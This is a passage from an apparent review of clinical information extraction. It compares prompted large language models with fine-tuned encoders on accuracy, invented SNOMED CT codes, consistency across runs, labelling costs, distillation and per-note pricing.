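| Label | Mentions in the test set | GPT-4o, prompted | BioBERT, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
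| Present | 8,622 | 0.937 | 0.975 | 0.976 |
| Absent | 2,594 | 0.891 | 0.972 | 0.975 |
| Possible | 652 | 0.692 | 0.787 | 0.759 |
| Hypothetical | 445 | 0.677 | 0.918 | 0.911 |
| Someone else's | 131 | 0.805 | 0.913 | 0.943 |

GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.891 on negation. If precision and recall were about equal, it would have missed roughly 280 of the 2,594 negated problems, compared with about 70 for BioBERT. The small fine-tuned Llama model did as well as BioBERT, so training on the labels seems to matter more than the type of model.

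The comparison has several weaknesses. Kocaman and colleagues sell competing software, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The dataset's rules forbid sending it to a cloud service, so the team replaced the medical terms and personal details before giving the text to GPT-4o, which may have made the task harder or easier.

The prompt also defined each label in a single line. Under i2b2's rules, pain is labeled hypothetical when a doctor prescribes a painkiller to take as needed. Few readers would infer this from the prompt's definition, which only mentions "a hypothetical scenario". GPT-4o's low score on that label is probably another case where the model was not given the annotators' rules.

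Detecting simple negation does not require a language model. NegEx, a 2001 set of rules that looks for words such as "no" and "denies", had an F1 of 0.897 in the same test, about the same as GPT-4o. NegEx's score appears to cover only the three quarters of negated mentions that it could match. Stinard's classifier, which also relies on cue phrases, reached 0.970 on a small sample of negated mentions.

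Negation is harder for models to recognise when the note has no negative word. In Thai notes, doctors write that a patient can lie flat, meaning the patient does not have orthopnoea (breathlessness when lying down). The models in the Thai study sometimes classified this phrase as an event or a body position.

Every system has difficulty with uncertainty. Of the 20 errors that Stinard's classifier made, 11 were mentions that it labelled as possible because they were near words such as "likely" or "concerning for", although doctors judged that the patient had the condition. Clinicians often use these words for diagnoses they are already treating. Even BioBERT, with thousands of training examples, scored only 0.787 on the "possible" label.

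Time is the attribute with the least direct evidence. *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, an April 2026 study of emergency stroke records, reports that complex time expressions caused 28% of the errors that two clinicians found. For example, the model struggled to tell whether "hypertension diagnosed several years ago" was still active. This takes medical knowledge, because high blood pressure usually persists for years while pneumonia does not. Vague narrative caused 45% of the errors, and ambiguous abbreviations such as "CA", which can mean cancer or cardiac arrest, caused 18%.

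Prompts can also cause errors about when an illness occurred. Mukherjee and colleagues did not mention past illnesses in their prompt, and they warn that the models may not have separated these from current illnesses without instructions to do so.

Family history has been measured even less. GPT-4o scored 0.805 on problems that belong to someone other than the patient, but on only 131 mentions, and Stinard's classifier scored 0.90 on ten. Jesus and colleagues report that their five models did worse on family history than on diabetes or obesity in Brazilian notes. No study here reports how often GPT-5.2 or later models mistake whose condition a note describes, an error that can put a relative's disease in the patient's record.

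### Unsupported values

Strong models now produce few unsupported values when they extract facts from a supplied text. The review of GPT-5.2's 83 apparent errors on multiple sclerosis notes found no clear case of an unsupported value. In the study of papers on microbes and cancer, the models often included information that the experts had left out, which the researchers checked against the papers. GPT-5 added information in 62 answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 51, and the papers supported all of it. Two of 64 such answers from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash were fabricated or distorted, as were seven of 69 from GPT-5 Nano.

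True hallucinations were also uncommon in the stroke study, making up 9% of errors, even though the models were small enough to run on the hospital's own computers. Hallucination rates are hard to compare across studies because researchers use the term differently. Chen and colleagues, for instance, applied it to responses that failed to address the prompt, such as when LLaMA 2 asked the user for a list of topics.

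Models are more likely to invent a value when the question implies there is one. *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks* (January 2026) asked models to find areas of very high activity in PET scan reports. Doctors often describe this activity with a number called SUVmax. A Llama model assumed SUVmax values that were not in the report in 75 cases, the most common error of any model on any task in the study.

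Vague wording has a similar effect. In *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, which used breast cancer reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in a field that should have been empty in 21 of 864 synthetic cases, typically when the text used a general term instead of the specific value the field required.

### Codes that do not exist

Hospitals often want a standard code for each entity as well as its name. SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary, gives every clinical concept a numeric code. The code is not in the note, so a model that writes one has to recall it from training, and recent models still invent many of these codes.

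Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to assign SNOMED CT codes to entities in 68 discharge summaries, the test portion of a set of 272. They tried three set-ups without any lookup. In the first, the models had to find the entities and give their character positions. In the second, the models quoted each entity instead of giving its position. In the third, they received the correct positions and only had to supply the codes.

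Between 11% and 19% of the codes the models wrote did not exist in the US edition of SNOMED CT. When each distinct code was counted once, the share rose to between 19% and 55%, because most invented codes appeared only a few times while common real ones recurred. The phrases that produced the most invented codes were short blood-test abbreviations, such as MCH and RDW. The 100 phrases with the most invented codes all had a valid code available in the third set-up, so gaps in SNOMED CT's coverage do not fully explain the errors.

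Many of the invented codes are easy to detect. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit that a program can calculate from the others, and in most set-ups it was wrong in more than 99% of the malformed codes. GPT-5.2 also tended to answer with codes from LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests. Some of these were the correct LOINC codes, but the one it gave for red blood cell volume was the code for tumour size. Another 3% to 5% of distinct codes were real but withdrawn.

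A lookup in the official list would catch codes that don't exist, but it can't tell whether an existing code is the right one. That is the larger problem, as the results from the third set-up show:

| Model | Code does not exist | Code exists but is wrong | Code is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 56% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 41% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | 39% |

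The last two columns depend on the reference labels, which are open to question. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system. They used the company's software to relabel the test set, removed the 13% of new labels that Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged as doubtful, and combined the rest with the original human labels. They acknowledge that this favours their system, which scored 0.90, and do not treat the comparison as fair. The figures for nonexistent codes depend only on the official list, so the relabelling does not affect them.

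Born and colleagues also tested retrieval, in which the model quoted the entities, a program found the five SNOMED CT names most similar to each, and the model chose among them. This almost eliminated invented codes. GPT-5.2 produced none, and each Claude model produced one.

The effect of retrieval on accuracy is less clear. F1 was 0.44 to 0.61 when the models quoted entities and recalled the codes, and fell to about 0.2 with retrieval. But the dataset's official score, which measures how well the text assigned to each code overlaps with the reference, rose from 0.05–0.09 to 0.12–0.15.

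The higher F1 scores may partly reflect entities that were found but given the wrong code. Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 0.55 when it had to find the entities itself, but chose the right code for only 45% of them when it was told where they were. On either measure, the models did much worse than KIRI, a dictionary-based system that scored 0.78 and 0.50, although KIRI was trained on the relabelled data.

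Retrieval limits a model to the candidates it receives, so the quality of the search matters. The Thai study used a reference set labelled by people and a more elaborate search, which reordered the candidates before taking the best match. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.45 when only the exact code counted, and 0.55 when closely related codes also counted. A typical near miss was the code for "insomnia" when the patient "cannot sleep", because "cannot sleep" has its own code. The two studies used different notes and labels, but the Thai result suggests that retrieval can do better than 0.2.

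The same two kinds of error occur with other code systems. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* (July 2026) tested GPT-5 on procedure codes for brain tumour operations. Across the set-ups, it produced 18.8 nonexistent codes and 15.6 misused real codes per 100 operative reports, so looking up whether each code exists would have caught a little over half of these errors. The number of errors depended heavily on the set-up. The worst version of GPT-5 made 105 such errors, and the three best made between two and eight each.

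### Different answers from the same text

A prompted model can give different answers to the same question about the same note. Developers often set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, to zero. This reduces the variation but does not always remove it. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that results varied across five runs of Claude models at temperature zero, when the task was to find names and other identifiers in notes. The researchers attribute this to the cloud service that ran the models, which offered no way to fix the random seed. A fine-tuned encoder on a hospital's own computer varies less, because it scores a fixed set of tags.

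Few extraction studies repeat their runs, and those that do show that variation depends on what the model is asked to extract. In the study of systematic reviews, the older models gave the same answer in two sessions for 76% to 91% of background data, such as a study's design, but only 45% to 66% of outcome data.

A newer model showed a similar pattern on a related task. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (November 2026) had GPT-5-mini rate papers' risk of several kinds of bias, five times each. All five ratings agreed in 62% of 1,019 assessments, ranging from 32% to 90% depending on the kind of bias. Rating bias requires more judgment than finding a drug name, so simple extraction is probably more stable. Taking the most common of the five answers barely improved accuracy, which suggests that many errors were consistent rather than random.

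Average scores can hide differences between identical runs. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models the same clinical questions in three identical rounds and checked whether quotations supported their claims. The share of GPT-5.4's claims with an exact quotation stayed between 98.2% and 98.4%, but its overall score ranged from 75.6 to 81.3. GPT-5.4 mini's overall score ranged from 60.3 to 68.8. A five-point difference between two models in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

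Switching to a new version of a model can change the results more than rerunning the same version. Chen, Maddali and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro, both from February 2025, did worse on lung disease notes than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were eight or nine months older. They suspect that the newer models' training conflicted with the strict output format in the prompts.

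The balance between kinds of error can also shift between newer and older models. In tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, newer open models tended to have higher precision and lower recall than older ones. Between Qwen 2 72B and Qwen 2.5 72B, precision rose from 76.7% to 80.9% and recall fell from 68.5% to 58.4%. The newer model recorded about a fifth fewer conditions from the same notes with the same prompt.

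## What labelled text costs and how much of it is needed

People have to label text before a system can learn the annotators' rules, whether through training or from examples in a prompt, and in medicine their time is expensive.

### How people make a gold standard

A team first writes guidelines that define each entity type and settle common disputes. The guidelines for CRAFT, a corpus labelled with biological processes and similar concepts, run to 47 pages with more than 100 examples, as Liu, Nishida and colleagues (2026) report in *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts*. Annotators practise on shared texts and then label the real ones, ideally with two people working separately on each text. A senior annotator resolves their disagreements, a step called adjudication.

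Hu, Zuo and colleagues, who compared encoders with fine-tuned Llama models, used five annotators. During annotator training, agreement (measured as F1) between the supervisor, an experienced medical student, and each of the other four ranged from about 75% to 82.5%. Their 1,292 training notes from one source average about 1,000 tokens, and each contains roughly 120 entities and 150 links from an entity to a detail such as its dose, body location or negation.

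Any careful reader can mark dates and phone numbers, but many labels need medical knowledge. In an example from Liu and colleagues, annotators labelled the phrase "melanin pigment synthesis in the hair, skin, and eyes" as generalized hypopigmentation, meaning too little pigment throughout the body. The phrase doesn't mention a lack of pigment, so the annotators had to infer it from the rest of the abstract.

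Experts also disagree with each other. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered 500 questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. They agreed on 65.2% of the answers before adjudication, which settled another 28.6%. The team dropped the remaining 6.2%. Agreement before adjudication fell from 83.3% on the first of three question levels to 61.4% on the third.

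Kappa can be low even when annotators usually agree, if one answer is much more common than the other. On 40 true-or-false questions about MIMIC records in the same study, the experts agreed 75% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. About 72.5% of the answers were "false". Two people who each answered "false" that often at random would agree about 60% of the time (0.725² + 0.275²), and kappa measures only agreement beyond that.

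### What the labelling costs

Liu and colleagues report that one expert took nearly six months to label 300 abstracts, or about three hours per abstract if the expert worked full-time. The labels came from an ontology (a structured vocabulary) of processes that disturb the body's balance. It has 29,367 concepts, so the expert had to recognise that the text referred to a concept and also find the right one in the ontology.

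Few studies report how long it takes to label a clinical note, and the closest figure comes from a related task. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing 3,108 checklists for grading AI-written notes, or 17.7 minutes each. At $100 an hour, that comes to $29.50 per checklist. If labelling a note took as long, two annotators would need a combined 295 hours to label the same 500 notes, which would cost $29,500 before adjudication. This estimate may be too low for a scheme as dense as the one Hu, Zuo and colleagues used, since it would allow only about four seconds for each entity or link.

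Annotators can work faster by correcting a model's suggestions, but the time saved varies. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), where annotators labelled opinions in ordinary text, suggestions cut the time per example by 30.5%. The paper also cites a 36% saving on X-ray images. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), where annotators labelled the roles that words play in a sentence, suggestions saved little time. Annotators rejected 19.7% of them and accepted only 6.6% unchanged.

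### Errors in human labels

Hu, Zuo and colleagues checked 40 sentences from each of their four datasets by hand and found an annotation error rate of 7.5%. The errors were entities that the models had found and the annotators had missed. If the rate is a share of sentences, it is 12 out of 160, and the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 13%.

Entities that annotators miss limit every system's score. Suppose a text contains 1,000 entities and the annotators missed 75 of them. A system that found all 1,000 would have a precision of 0.925 and an F1 of 0.96, because the 75 unlabelled entities would count as false positives.

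Annotators are probably more likely to miss concepts that a text implies without naming. Liu and colleagues examined 104 apparent false positives from their labelling system in 20 passages and found that the text supported 18 of them (17.3%). The original annotators had marked 37 concepts in those passages, so they had missed about a third of the 55 now known. Labels also go out of date. Annotators labelled CRAFT in 2010 using some terms that its vocabulary has since dropped.

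Hiring more annotators helps, but *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) argues that this does not scale. The study combined human and model labels of clinical trial protocols, used another model to resolve disagreements, and had people review only the doubtful cases and a random sample.

### How many texts an encoder needs

Ye and Mitchell tested how quickly encoders improve with more labels. They trained three encoders on 20, 40 and then 100 abstracts from MedMentions, the corpus of abstracts with 21 types of concept. They also prompted Mistral Small 3.1 with ten examples drawn from the same training abstracts. The table gives F1 on 40 test abstracts.

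| Labelled abstracts | BioLinkBERT | PubMedBERT | BioBERT | Mistral, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.356 | 0.370 | 0.332 | 0.433 |
| 40 | 0.403 | 0.411 | 0.365 | 0.449 |
| 100 | 0.490 | 0.502 | 0.464 | 0.454 |

Mistral gained little from more labels because it was never given more than ten examples at a time, so extra abstracts only improved the choice of examples. The encoders kept improving, and Ye and Mitchell estimate that the best of them overtakes Mistral at about 60 abstracts. With all 2,635 training abstracts, PubMedBERT led by 0.13 on the full test set.

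Sixty MedMentions abstracts contain about 2,700 entities, at about 45 per abstract, and an annotator would have to mark each one and choose among 21 types for it. The crossover point is specific to this corpus and to a 24-billion-parameter model from March 2025. A stronger prompted model would probably stay ahead until more abstracts were labelled. Fine-tuned large models need fewer labels than encoders, according to Hu, Zuo and colleagues, but they cost more to run.

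### Training on wrong labels

Cheaper labels contain more errors, so Ye and Mitchell also measured how much those errors affect models trained or prompted with them. They had four prompted models label the MedMentions training abstracts, then removed wrong labels at random to create sets with different noise levels. The noise level appears to be one minus the models' F1 against the human labels, so it includes missed entities. Ye and Mitchell then trained BioLinkBERT on each set and, separately, gave Mistral ten examples from each.

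| Source of labels | BioLinkBERT at 10%, 50% and 60% noise | Mistral at 10%, 50% and 60% noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.595, 0.494, – | 0.481, 0.471, – |
| Mistral | 0.598, 0.521, – | 0.497, 0.487, – |
| Phi-4 | 0.591, 0.455, 0.412 | 0.491, 0.433, 0.420 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.594, 0.463, 0.418 | 0.483, 0.483, 0.471 |

As label noise rose from 10% to 50%, the encoder's score fell by 0.08 to 0.14, and prompted Mistral's fell by at most 0.06. Ye and Mitchell correctly conclude that prompting is more robust to bad labels, but the encoder still scored higher at 50% noise with labels from three of the four sources. Prompting scored clearly higher only with Gemma's labels. The prompted scores come from the small single-run test in the previous section, so small differences mean little.

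Labels from Phi-4 and Gemma, which tended to omit entities, harmed the encoder more than labels from GPT-4o and Mistral did. Training treats every unmarked word as a non-entity, so an encoder trained on incomplete labels learns to miss entities.

BioLinkBERT scored 0.490 with 100 clean abstracts and between 0.455 and 0.521 with 2,635 abstracts at 50% noise, so the extra abstracts did not make up for the noise.

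### A large model as the annotator

A hospital can have a large model label its notes and then train a small one on the result. The model-made labels are called silver labels, and the training is called distillation, with the large model as teacher and the small one as student. There are usually four steps:

1. People label a small set of notes, and developers use some of them to refine a prompt.
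2. The teacher labels thousands of other notes with that prompt.
3. The developers train an encoder on those silver labels.
4. They test the encoder on human labels that it has not seen.

Posada, Datta and colleagues at Stanford (2026) used this method in *SHIELD* to find names, dates and other identifiers that hospitals must remove before sharing notes. Two of 12 trained labellers reviewed each of 1,394 notes, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled about 13,000 other notes. The team trained DeBERTa v3, an encoder with 184 million parameters, on those notes. The table gives precision and recall for some of the nine types of identifier.

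| Type | Teacher: precision, recall | Student: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.97, 0.94 |
| Patients' names | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.96, 0.88 |
| Ages | 0.85, 0.90 | 0.71, 0.78 |
| Hospitals and other organisations | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.61, 0.79 |
| Locations | 0.86, 0.66 | 0.78, 0.55 |
| Average of all nine types | 0.91, 0.90 | 0.85, 0.81 |

The student had lower recall than the teacher on every type. Of the 1,031 patient names, the teacher missed about 50 and the student about 125, although some of these were partial matches that did not meet the scoring rule. A missed name can stay in a note that the hospital believes is anonymous.

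Like the teacher, the student marked too many organisations and missed many locations. Training on thousands of notes should average out the teacher's random errors, but the student learns the consistent ones.

The comparison may overstate both models' accuracy. A large model marked the notes before the human labellers saw them, so the gold standard may omit some of the same items as the models. The test notes are also short, averaging 168 words, and all come from one health system. On the i2b2 notes, which came from elsewhere, the student's recall fell to 0.79 for patients' names and 0.39 for hospitals.

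### How Stanford estimated the cost of using the teacher alone

Posada and colleagues estimate that running Gemini 2.5 Flash over Stanford's whole archive of 158 billion tokens would cost about $694,000. Input would cost about $24,000 at the discounted batch price, and the other $670,000, or 97%, would pay for 536 billion output tokens. The team scaled up the output token count from an earlier de-identification system rather than measuring it on Gemini, and they call it a conservative lower bound.

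The estimate looks too high because it implies that the model would write 3.4 tokens for every token it read, although it only has to list the identifiers. The notes in SHIELD average about 290 tokens and 7.4 identifiers. If each identifier takes 20 tokens to list with its type and a confidence score, the output would be about 150 tokens, half as long as the note. At that ratio, the output for the whole archive would cost about $100,000.

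The estimate also omits the roughly 900 tokens of instructions that the model has to read with every note. If the archive's notes are as short as SHIELD's, including the instructions would raise the cost of reading from $24,000 to nearly $100,000. With both corrections, the total is about $200,000, less than a third of the published figure. The total would be higher if the model also wrote out its reasoning, and it would double at the standard rate, which is twice the price per token assumed here.

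The case for distillation still holds after the correction, because labelling 13,000 notes of this length would cost under $20 on either set of assumptions. Most of the expense is human labour, since the 1,394 notes needed 2,788 separate readings, or about 230 hours at five minutes each. Whether a student model is worth building also depends on the volume of notes, which the next section covers.

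Longer records cost more to label. Labelling 5,000 hospital admissions with GPT-5-mini cost $678, or about 14 cents each, in *OmitEHR* (2026), which trained a small model to help find omissions in hospital summaries.

### When the teacher's labels are poor

Liu and colleagues produced silver labels even more cheaply, labelling more than 90,000 abstracts for under $150. That seems to cover only the GPT-4o mini fees. The team ran the first stage with Llama 3 8B on its own hardware at 22.8 seconds per abstract, or about 570 hours on one GPU.

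The labels were for a vocabulary of phenotypes, the observable signs of disease, and for the ontology that took an expert six months. Checked against human labels, the silver labels had an F1 of 0.554 on phenotypes and only 0.276 on the harder ontology. Liu and colleagues then trained the same model on different amounts of data. The ranges in the table cover three ways of organising the concepts.

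| Training labels | Passages | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human, harder ontology | 200 | 0.385–0.440 |
| Human, harder ontology | 2,458 | 0.731–0.786 |
| Silver, harder ontology | 200 | 0.137–0.185 |
| Silver, harder ontology | 16,415 | 0.173–0.177 |
| Silver, phenotypes | 200 | 0.167–0.204 |
| Silver, phenotypes | 47,152 | 0.353–0.367 |

On the harder ontology, 200 passages labelled by people were more than twice as useful as 16,415 labelled by models, although the test sets differed. Adding labels from models hardly helped on that ontology, but adding more of them did raise the score on phenotypes, where the labels were better.

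The silver labels' one advantage was coverage. They include 54% of the concepts in the harder ontology and 69% of the phenotypes, while the human labels include only 2.35% of each vocabulary's concepts. When a passage contained a concept that was absent from the training data, models trained on silver labels gave answers closer to the right branch of the vocabulary. Adding a second model, trained on human labels, to choose among nearby concepts raised F1 on the harder ontology from 0.172 to 0.398.

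For assigning codes, an existing vocabulary can also replace some of the labels. In *SNO-PI* (2026), an encoder trained on SNOMED CT's terms, with no labelled notes, chose the right code for 71% of the marked phrases whose concepts did not appear in the training notes and 85% of those whose concepts did.

### A small model that accepts new types

GLiNER, a different kind of encoder, can look for entity types that nobody labelled in its training data. It takes the text and the names of the wanted types, such as "drug" or "allergy". It turns each name and each stretch of text into a list of numbers, then returns the stretches whose numbers closely match those of a name.

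Yazdani, Stepanov and Teodoro (2025), in *GLiNER-BioMed*, built a medical version of GLiNER from silver labels. A 70-billion-parameter medical model labelled 10,000 passages, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on those labels then labelled another 105,000. The smaller model was faster because it didn't need examples in its prompt.

With no labelled examples of the types it had to find, the best student model had an F1 of 0.598 across eight medical corpora. The 70-billion-parameter teacher model, which supplied the first labels, scored 0.363 when prompted directly. The student's extra training data probably helped it outperform the teacher. Trained only on silver (model-generated) medical labels, the student had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.30. Adding 19,000 general texts raised its recall to 0.63 and lowered its precision to 0.57. The team did not test any leading commercial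 model.

Labelled examples still improved the results. A variant that processes type names separately from the text scored 0.549 with no examples, 0.704 with 10, 0.760 with 50 and 0.849 with the full training sets. A team could start without labels and use the early results to decide how many examples to label.

### Prompting still needs a labelled test set

A prompted model needs no training labels, but measuring its error rate requires human labels, even when the model is used as an annotator. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on 500 hand-labelled reports before relying on its labels. The model's F1 was 0.918 for finding statements about change over time and 0.832 for extracting how the disease had progressed.

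The notes used to refine a prompt should not also be used to test it. *Enhancing Biomedical Named Entity Recognition using GLiNER-BioMed with Targeted Dictionary-Based Post-processing* (Mehta, 2025) describes a GLiNER-BioMed model fine-tuned on abstracts about the gut and the brain. Mehta studied the model's errors on 40 abstracts and wrote rules to correct them, such as a list of genes that the model had mistaken for chemicals. The rules raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.83 on those abstracts but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.77 on an unseen test set. Prompt rules written after studying a model's errors could fail on new notes in the same way.

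The size of the test set depends on the rarest item that matters. To measure a recall of about 0.90 to within five percentage points, a team needs roughly 140 true cases. If 5% of notes mention the condition, the team would have to label about 2,800 randomly chosen notes to find them. Even that may be too few when several cases come from the same note, because a model tends to find or miss them together. In SHIELD, the student model's recall on web and email addresses was 0.67, but with only 82 of them in the test set, the 95% interval ran from 0.52 to 0.83.

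## What extraction costs to run

A team pays once for an extraction system's labels, engineering and testing, then pays for computing on every note. Encoders have a high one-off cost but run for a fraction of a cent per note. Prompted models need far fewer labels but cost more to run. Fine-tuned large models need both labels and powerful hardware, but they are more accurate than encoders in most comparisons.

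### Encoders and fine-tuned large models on the same hardware

Hu, Zuo and colleagues, whose error counts appeared earlier, also measured the computing resources each model used. They fine-tuned encoders and five Llama models on 1,413 of their 1,588 labelled notes and ran them on the other 175, using Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs). The table compares the encoders with two of the Llama models, with times per note averaged over the test notes.

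| Measure | Encoder | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, UT Physicians (exact F1) | 0.921 | 0.929 | 0.932 |
| Entities, i2b2 (exact F1) | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.872 |
| Relations, UT Physicians (exact F1) | 0.898 | 0.936 | 0.937 |
| Relations, i2b2 (exact F1) | 0.703 | 0.739 | 0.744 |
| Training time (GPU hours) | 96.8 | 38.6 | 273.5 |
| Training energy (kWh) | 15.7 | 13.2 | 101.2 |
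| Time per test note (seconds) | 1.7 | 8.9 | 45.3 |
| Energy for all 175 test notes (kWh) | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

The 70B model's lead over the encoder on entities grows from one point at UT Physicians to seven on i2b2, but its lead on relations is about four points on both. The team left the i2b2 notes out of training, but they are not completely unfamiliar, because some come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the same hospital as MIMIC-III, which supplied 25 training notes.

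Hu, Zuo and colleagues report that the Llama models ran 5 to 28 times slower than the encoder on average. The ratio ranges from 4 to 52 depending on the model and the source of the notes. At the speeds in the table, one copy of the encoder would take about 20 days to process a million notes, compared with about 103 days for one copy of the 8B model and 524 days for one copy of the 70B model.

The 70B model probably used about twice the GPU time that the paper reports. It needed two GPUs to run, but the reported 2.2 GPU hours equal the running time of a single machine. Counting both GPUs gives 4.4 hours, or 53 times the encoder's GPU time. The energy figure seems to leave out the second GPU too, since 0.81 kWh over 2.2 hours is roughly what one A100 draws. Counting both would give about 1.6 kWh, but that much electricity costs well under a dollar, and the main expense is the hardware.

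The 8B model is more efficient than the 70B model. On the i2b2 notes, it gained 5.4 points on entities, compared with 7.4 for the 70B model, and nearly as many points as the 70B model on relations, with about a tenth of the GPU time. Hu, Zuo and colleagues recommend encoders for hospitals with plenty of labelled notes, and large models where labels are scarce.

*Do LLMs Surpass Encoders for Biomedical NER?* (2025) found a much wider gap in speed. The study fine-tuned Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and four encoders on five corpora. The better large model beat the best encoder by about 2 points on three corpora and by 8 points on a fourth, and lost by half a point on the fifth. The 8-point gain came from a set of Reddit posts about drug use with only 80 entities in the test set, on which no model scored above 0.32.

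According to the study's abstract, the large models cost 10 to 100 times as much as the encoders. In its timings, the large models took 35 to 260 times as long, even though they ran on two GPUs and the encoders on one. The output format probably accounts for much of the difference. The large models had to write a tag for every word, including those outside any entity, so long passages took them up to 12 seconds each.

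Large models also seem to handle a change in writing style better. In *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025) trained a Japanese encoder and a Japanese version of Llama 3.1 8B to find disease names in published case reports, then tested both on progress notes, the short updates that doctors write during a patient's stay. The table shows exact F1 out of 100, with GPT-4o for comparison.

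| Model | Case reports | Progress notes |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, fine-tuned | 73.7 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 78.4 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with one labelled note | 53.4 | 49.9 |

The encoder lost 13.9 points and Llama lost 8.6. When Shimizu and colleagues trained on progress notes and tested on case reports, the encoder lost 24.2 points and Llama lost 14.7. The encoder had no medical pretraining, so a clinical encoder might have lost less. Ten physicians wrote the progress notes by each rewriting the same ten exam-style cases in the style of their own notes, so these were not real hospital records. They test differences in style well but cover few diseases. The encoder still beat prompted GPT-4o by ten points on notes unlike those it had trained on.

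Fine-tuned large models can also need fewer labels. *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (Peng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders and generative models on five clinical datasets. Two 8-billion-parameter models had the best average F1 on entities, 0.7 to 3.3 points above the rest. A large model first trained on several other extraction datasets came within 0.005 F1 of its full-label score using only 20% of the new dataset's training labels. A hospital can use this method only if it can get suitable datasets that someone else has labelled.

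### The price of one prompted note

Companies that sell access to prompted models charge by the token, at different rates for the text a model reads (input) and the text it writes (output):

cost per note = calls per note × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and $2 and $10 for the smaller GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic charges the same for Claude Mythos 5.1 as OpenAI does for Astra. These are list prices from autumn 2026, before GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

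Both companies halve these prices for batch jobs, which return results later instead of immediately. They also charge less for cached input, meaning text at the start of a prompt that the model has recently processed in another call. Cached input costs 10% of the usual price for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI, and 2.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic.

Suppose a team asks ten questions about a 1,000-token note, roughly the average length at UT Physicians. The general instructions take 500 tokens, each question with its rules takes 100, and each answer with a short quotation takes 30. The table applies one saving after another, using GPT-6 Astra.

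| Set-up | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten calls, one question each | 16,000 | 300 | 17.5 cents |
| One call with all ten questions | 2,500 | 300 | 4.0 cents |
| + batch price | 2,500 | 300 | 2.0 cents |
| + 30% of the note removed as copied text | 2,200 | 300 | 1.9 cents |
| + instructions and questions cached | 2,200 (1,500 cached) | 300 | 1.2 cents |

Grouping the questions saves the most money because the model processes the note once instead of ten times. It may reduce accuracy, since Spaanderman and colleagues found that models did better on tumour reports when the task was split into a series of smaller questions. If the same discounts apply to GPT-6 Sol, every figure in the table would be a fifth as high with that model, and the last row would be about a quarter of a cent.

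By the last row, almost two thirds of the cost is for the 300 tokens of answers. Output makes up an even larger share if the model reasons before it answers, because companies bill reasoning as output. A thousand tokens of reasoning would add 2.5 cents at the batch price and triple the cost of processing the note.

Extracting everything in a note costs far more than answering ten questions. If a UT Physicians note has 120 entities and 150 links, and each takes 20 tokens, the output is 5,400 tokens, which costs 13.5 cents at GPT-6 Astra's batch price. MIMIC-Note-Extract cost only 0.6 cents per discharge summary, partly because it used rules for some of the work.

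### Paying to read copied text

Removing copied text saved little in the example because the note was short. It matters more when a model reads a patient's whole record. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a program that removes copied text. Epic, a widely used hospital record system, stores which templates and earlier notes each note drew on. TRACE compares the note with those sources, deletes the template text and keeps only the first copy of each copied passage. A second step removes long passages that recur across notes or patients.

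TRACE removed 47.3% of the text in a random sample of 1,000 Stanford patients' records. In the records used to test extraction, it removed 24% for liver transplant patients and 31% for women giving birth. With the shortened text, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average F1 rose by 0.004 for the transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for the births. TRACE's second step can delete repeated findings that matter, such as those in a physical examination template.

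The average record in the sample was about 466,000 tokens long, judging by the reported token savings, so reading one costs about $4.66 at GPT-6 Astra's standard price. TRACE saves $2.20 of that. Cahoon and colleagues estimate that Stanford would save about $4.5 million a year if doctors asked one question about the full record at each of its 2.06 million annual patient encounters. Cleaning the records of all 3 million patients would cost about $13,400, plus $1,200 a year for new notes.

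The estimate assumes full prices. Either a caching or a batch discount would reduce the savings, while OpenAI's doubled price per input token for very long prompts would increase them. The savings are also smaller for the many tools that search the record first and send the model only the relevant passages.

### Published costs that do not match their token counts

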